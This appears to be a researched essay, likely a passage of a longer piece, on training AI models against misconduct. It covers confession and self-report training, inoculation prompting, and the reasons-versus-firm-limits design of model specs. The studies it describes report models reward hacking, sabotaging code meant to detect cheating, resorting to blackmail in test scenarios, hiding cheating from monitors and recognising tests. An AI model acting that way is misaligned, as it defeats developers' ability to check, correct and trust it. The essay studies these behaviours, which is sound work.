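Training a model to admit misconduct is a small step from rewarding it for admitting failure. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a method it calls confessions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*. After its main answer, the model writes a second text saying whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI rewards that text only for honesty, and its content doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A university would have to cut its usual penalty by about 94% before a student would benefit from confessing, whereas OpenAI removed the penalty for confessing entirely.

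In OpenAI's tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules and then failed to confess about 4.4% of the time on average. In some hacking tests it confessed to nearly 90% of its breaches. The 4.4% may be a share of all answers, in which case the rate among breaches would be higher. If the model broke the rules in a fifth of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its breaches.

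Rewarding honest confessions also requires knowing whether they are true. During training, a developer can use tasks where it knows what the model did, but it must hope that the habit carries over to breaches nobody can see. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) offers some evidence that it does. The researchers trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever the agents covertly misbehaved. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6%. The agents trained on misbehaviour they were told to commit, but they also reported misbehaviour that nobody had requested.

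*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training could in theory make a model's ordinary work worse, because it alters the same model that does that work. The paper's method puts honest reporting in a separate component and switches that component off while the model works.

### Permitting the forbidden act

A developer can also change the rule to allow the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic told models how to cheat on the coding tasks it uses to train its Claude models, then trained them on those tasks. Once the models learned to cheat (known as reward hacking), they also misbehaved in other ways. When researchers asked the model in the main experiment to write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. But when the training instructions described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still cheated without becoming more widely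 misaligned, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026).

Jose and Stastny reproduced this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass only by cheating. They scored how often the model misbehaved in other situations, such as one where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. In five training runs without permission to cheat, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Models that had received permission, in words such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

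An earlier study suggests why permission might work. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of bad behaviour with prompts that asked for it, then removed the request. They trained one model on programs that passed a given test but failed others, with instructions to write such programs. It later cheated less than a model trained on the same programs without the instructions. The researchers think a model trained this way learns to misbehave on request rather than as a general habit.

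The method is fragile. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction made it far less effective. Jose and Stastny report that another team's replication found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model endorsed the idea and defended it in debate, but after it learned to cheat, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than with no permission. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions may leave bad behaviour in place until something in the context triggers it.

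Allowing AI use does not stop the behaviour either. If a lecturer permits chatbots in homework, students who use them no longer break the rules, but she still doesn't know what her students can do unaided.

### How far the comparison with people holds

A fine or a threat of expulsion acts on a person who already has wishes and scruples, though the Haifa day-care fine may have changed how parents felt about being late. Training produces a model's dispositions. Hochberg points out that evolution has to wait for useful mutations to appear by chance, whereas training moves a model directly towards whatever earns more reward. A penalty in training can therefore create behaviour that the monitor misses, even if the model never behaved that way before.

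An AI system can conceal its misconduct without intending to. Hochberg counts cheating as concealed if the monitor catches it less often, "whatever the reason". By that definition, a model that drifts into a kind of cheating the monitor doesn't recognise is concealing it, even if the model has nothing like a student's fear of being caught.

A penalty for one kind of misconduct can also affect others, because a model uses the same weights for everything it does. A university, by contrast, would not expect a rule about essays to change how students behave in the laboratory. When Anthropic gave its cheating models standard safety training, they behaved well in conversations that resembled the training but remained misaligned when they worked as agents.

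Developers have large advantages in checking, however. They can run one model a thousand times on the same task, read its internal activity, and retrain it or throw it away. They can also set problems that can only be passed by cheating, as Jose and Stastny did, which a lecturer can't do with an essay question. The advantage shrinks if a model can tell when it is being tested, and Hochberg says language models often can.

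Outsiders lack these advantages because the companies hold nearly all the evidence. Hochberg wants the companies to report incidents to an independent body, along with each fix and whether a separate monitor confirmed that it worked.

### Reasons or firm limits?

Some developers think a model will behave better if it understands why a rule exists. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover.

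Anthropic's research gives this idea some support. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers put a Claude model in invented situations where it could reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail. The model used such means 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in similar situations cut the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

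Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on situations like those in the test can improve its score without improving its behaviour on other checks. The model then behaves worse than its score suggests, and the developer can no longer use the test to detect this.

In a second experiment, reported in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models the same five rules using one of three documents. The first only stated the rules, the second gave reasons for them, and the third broke them down into many detailed subrules. The researchers measured how often the models reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful actions.

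| Model | Rules alone | Rules with subrules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Giving a model reasons for its rules may not protect them against later training that rewards breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave a model rules with no reasons, rules justified only by the authority of the document containing them, or rules derived from a single value, then rewarded the model for breaking them. Compliance broke down in all three cases, and the reasons made little difference. The single value was loyalty to America, an odd basis for a rule against causing harm, so better reasons might have held up longer.

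General principles also leave a model to decide what they mean. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on one broad principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, was quite well aligned. More specific principles gave the developers better control over particular behaviour.

OpenAI therefore keeps firm limits alongside its values. Its models must follow a chain of command, which sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict, and must not pursue the general good on their own initiative. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a model acting on its own idea of the good could do great harm if that idea were mistaken, and could justify breaking almost any rule.

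A developer can publish better principles without its models fully following them. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one and complains that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

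Firm limits are also easier to check. Testers can establish whether a model gave someone instructions for making a weapon, but they may well disagree about whether it showed enough care.
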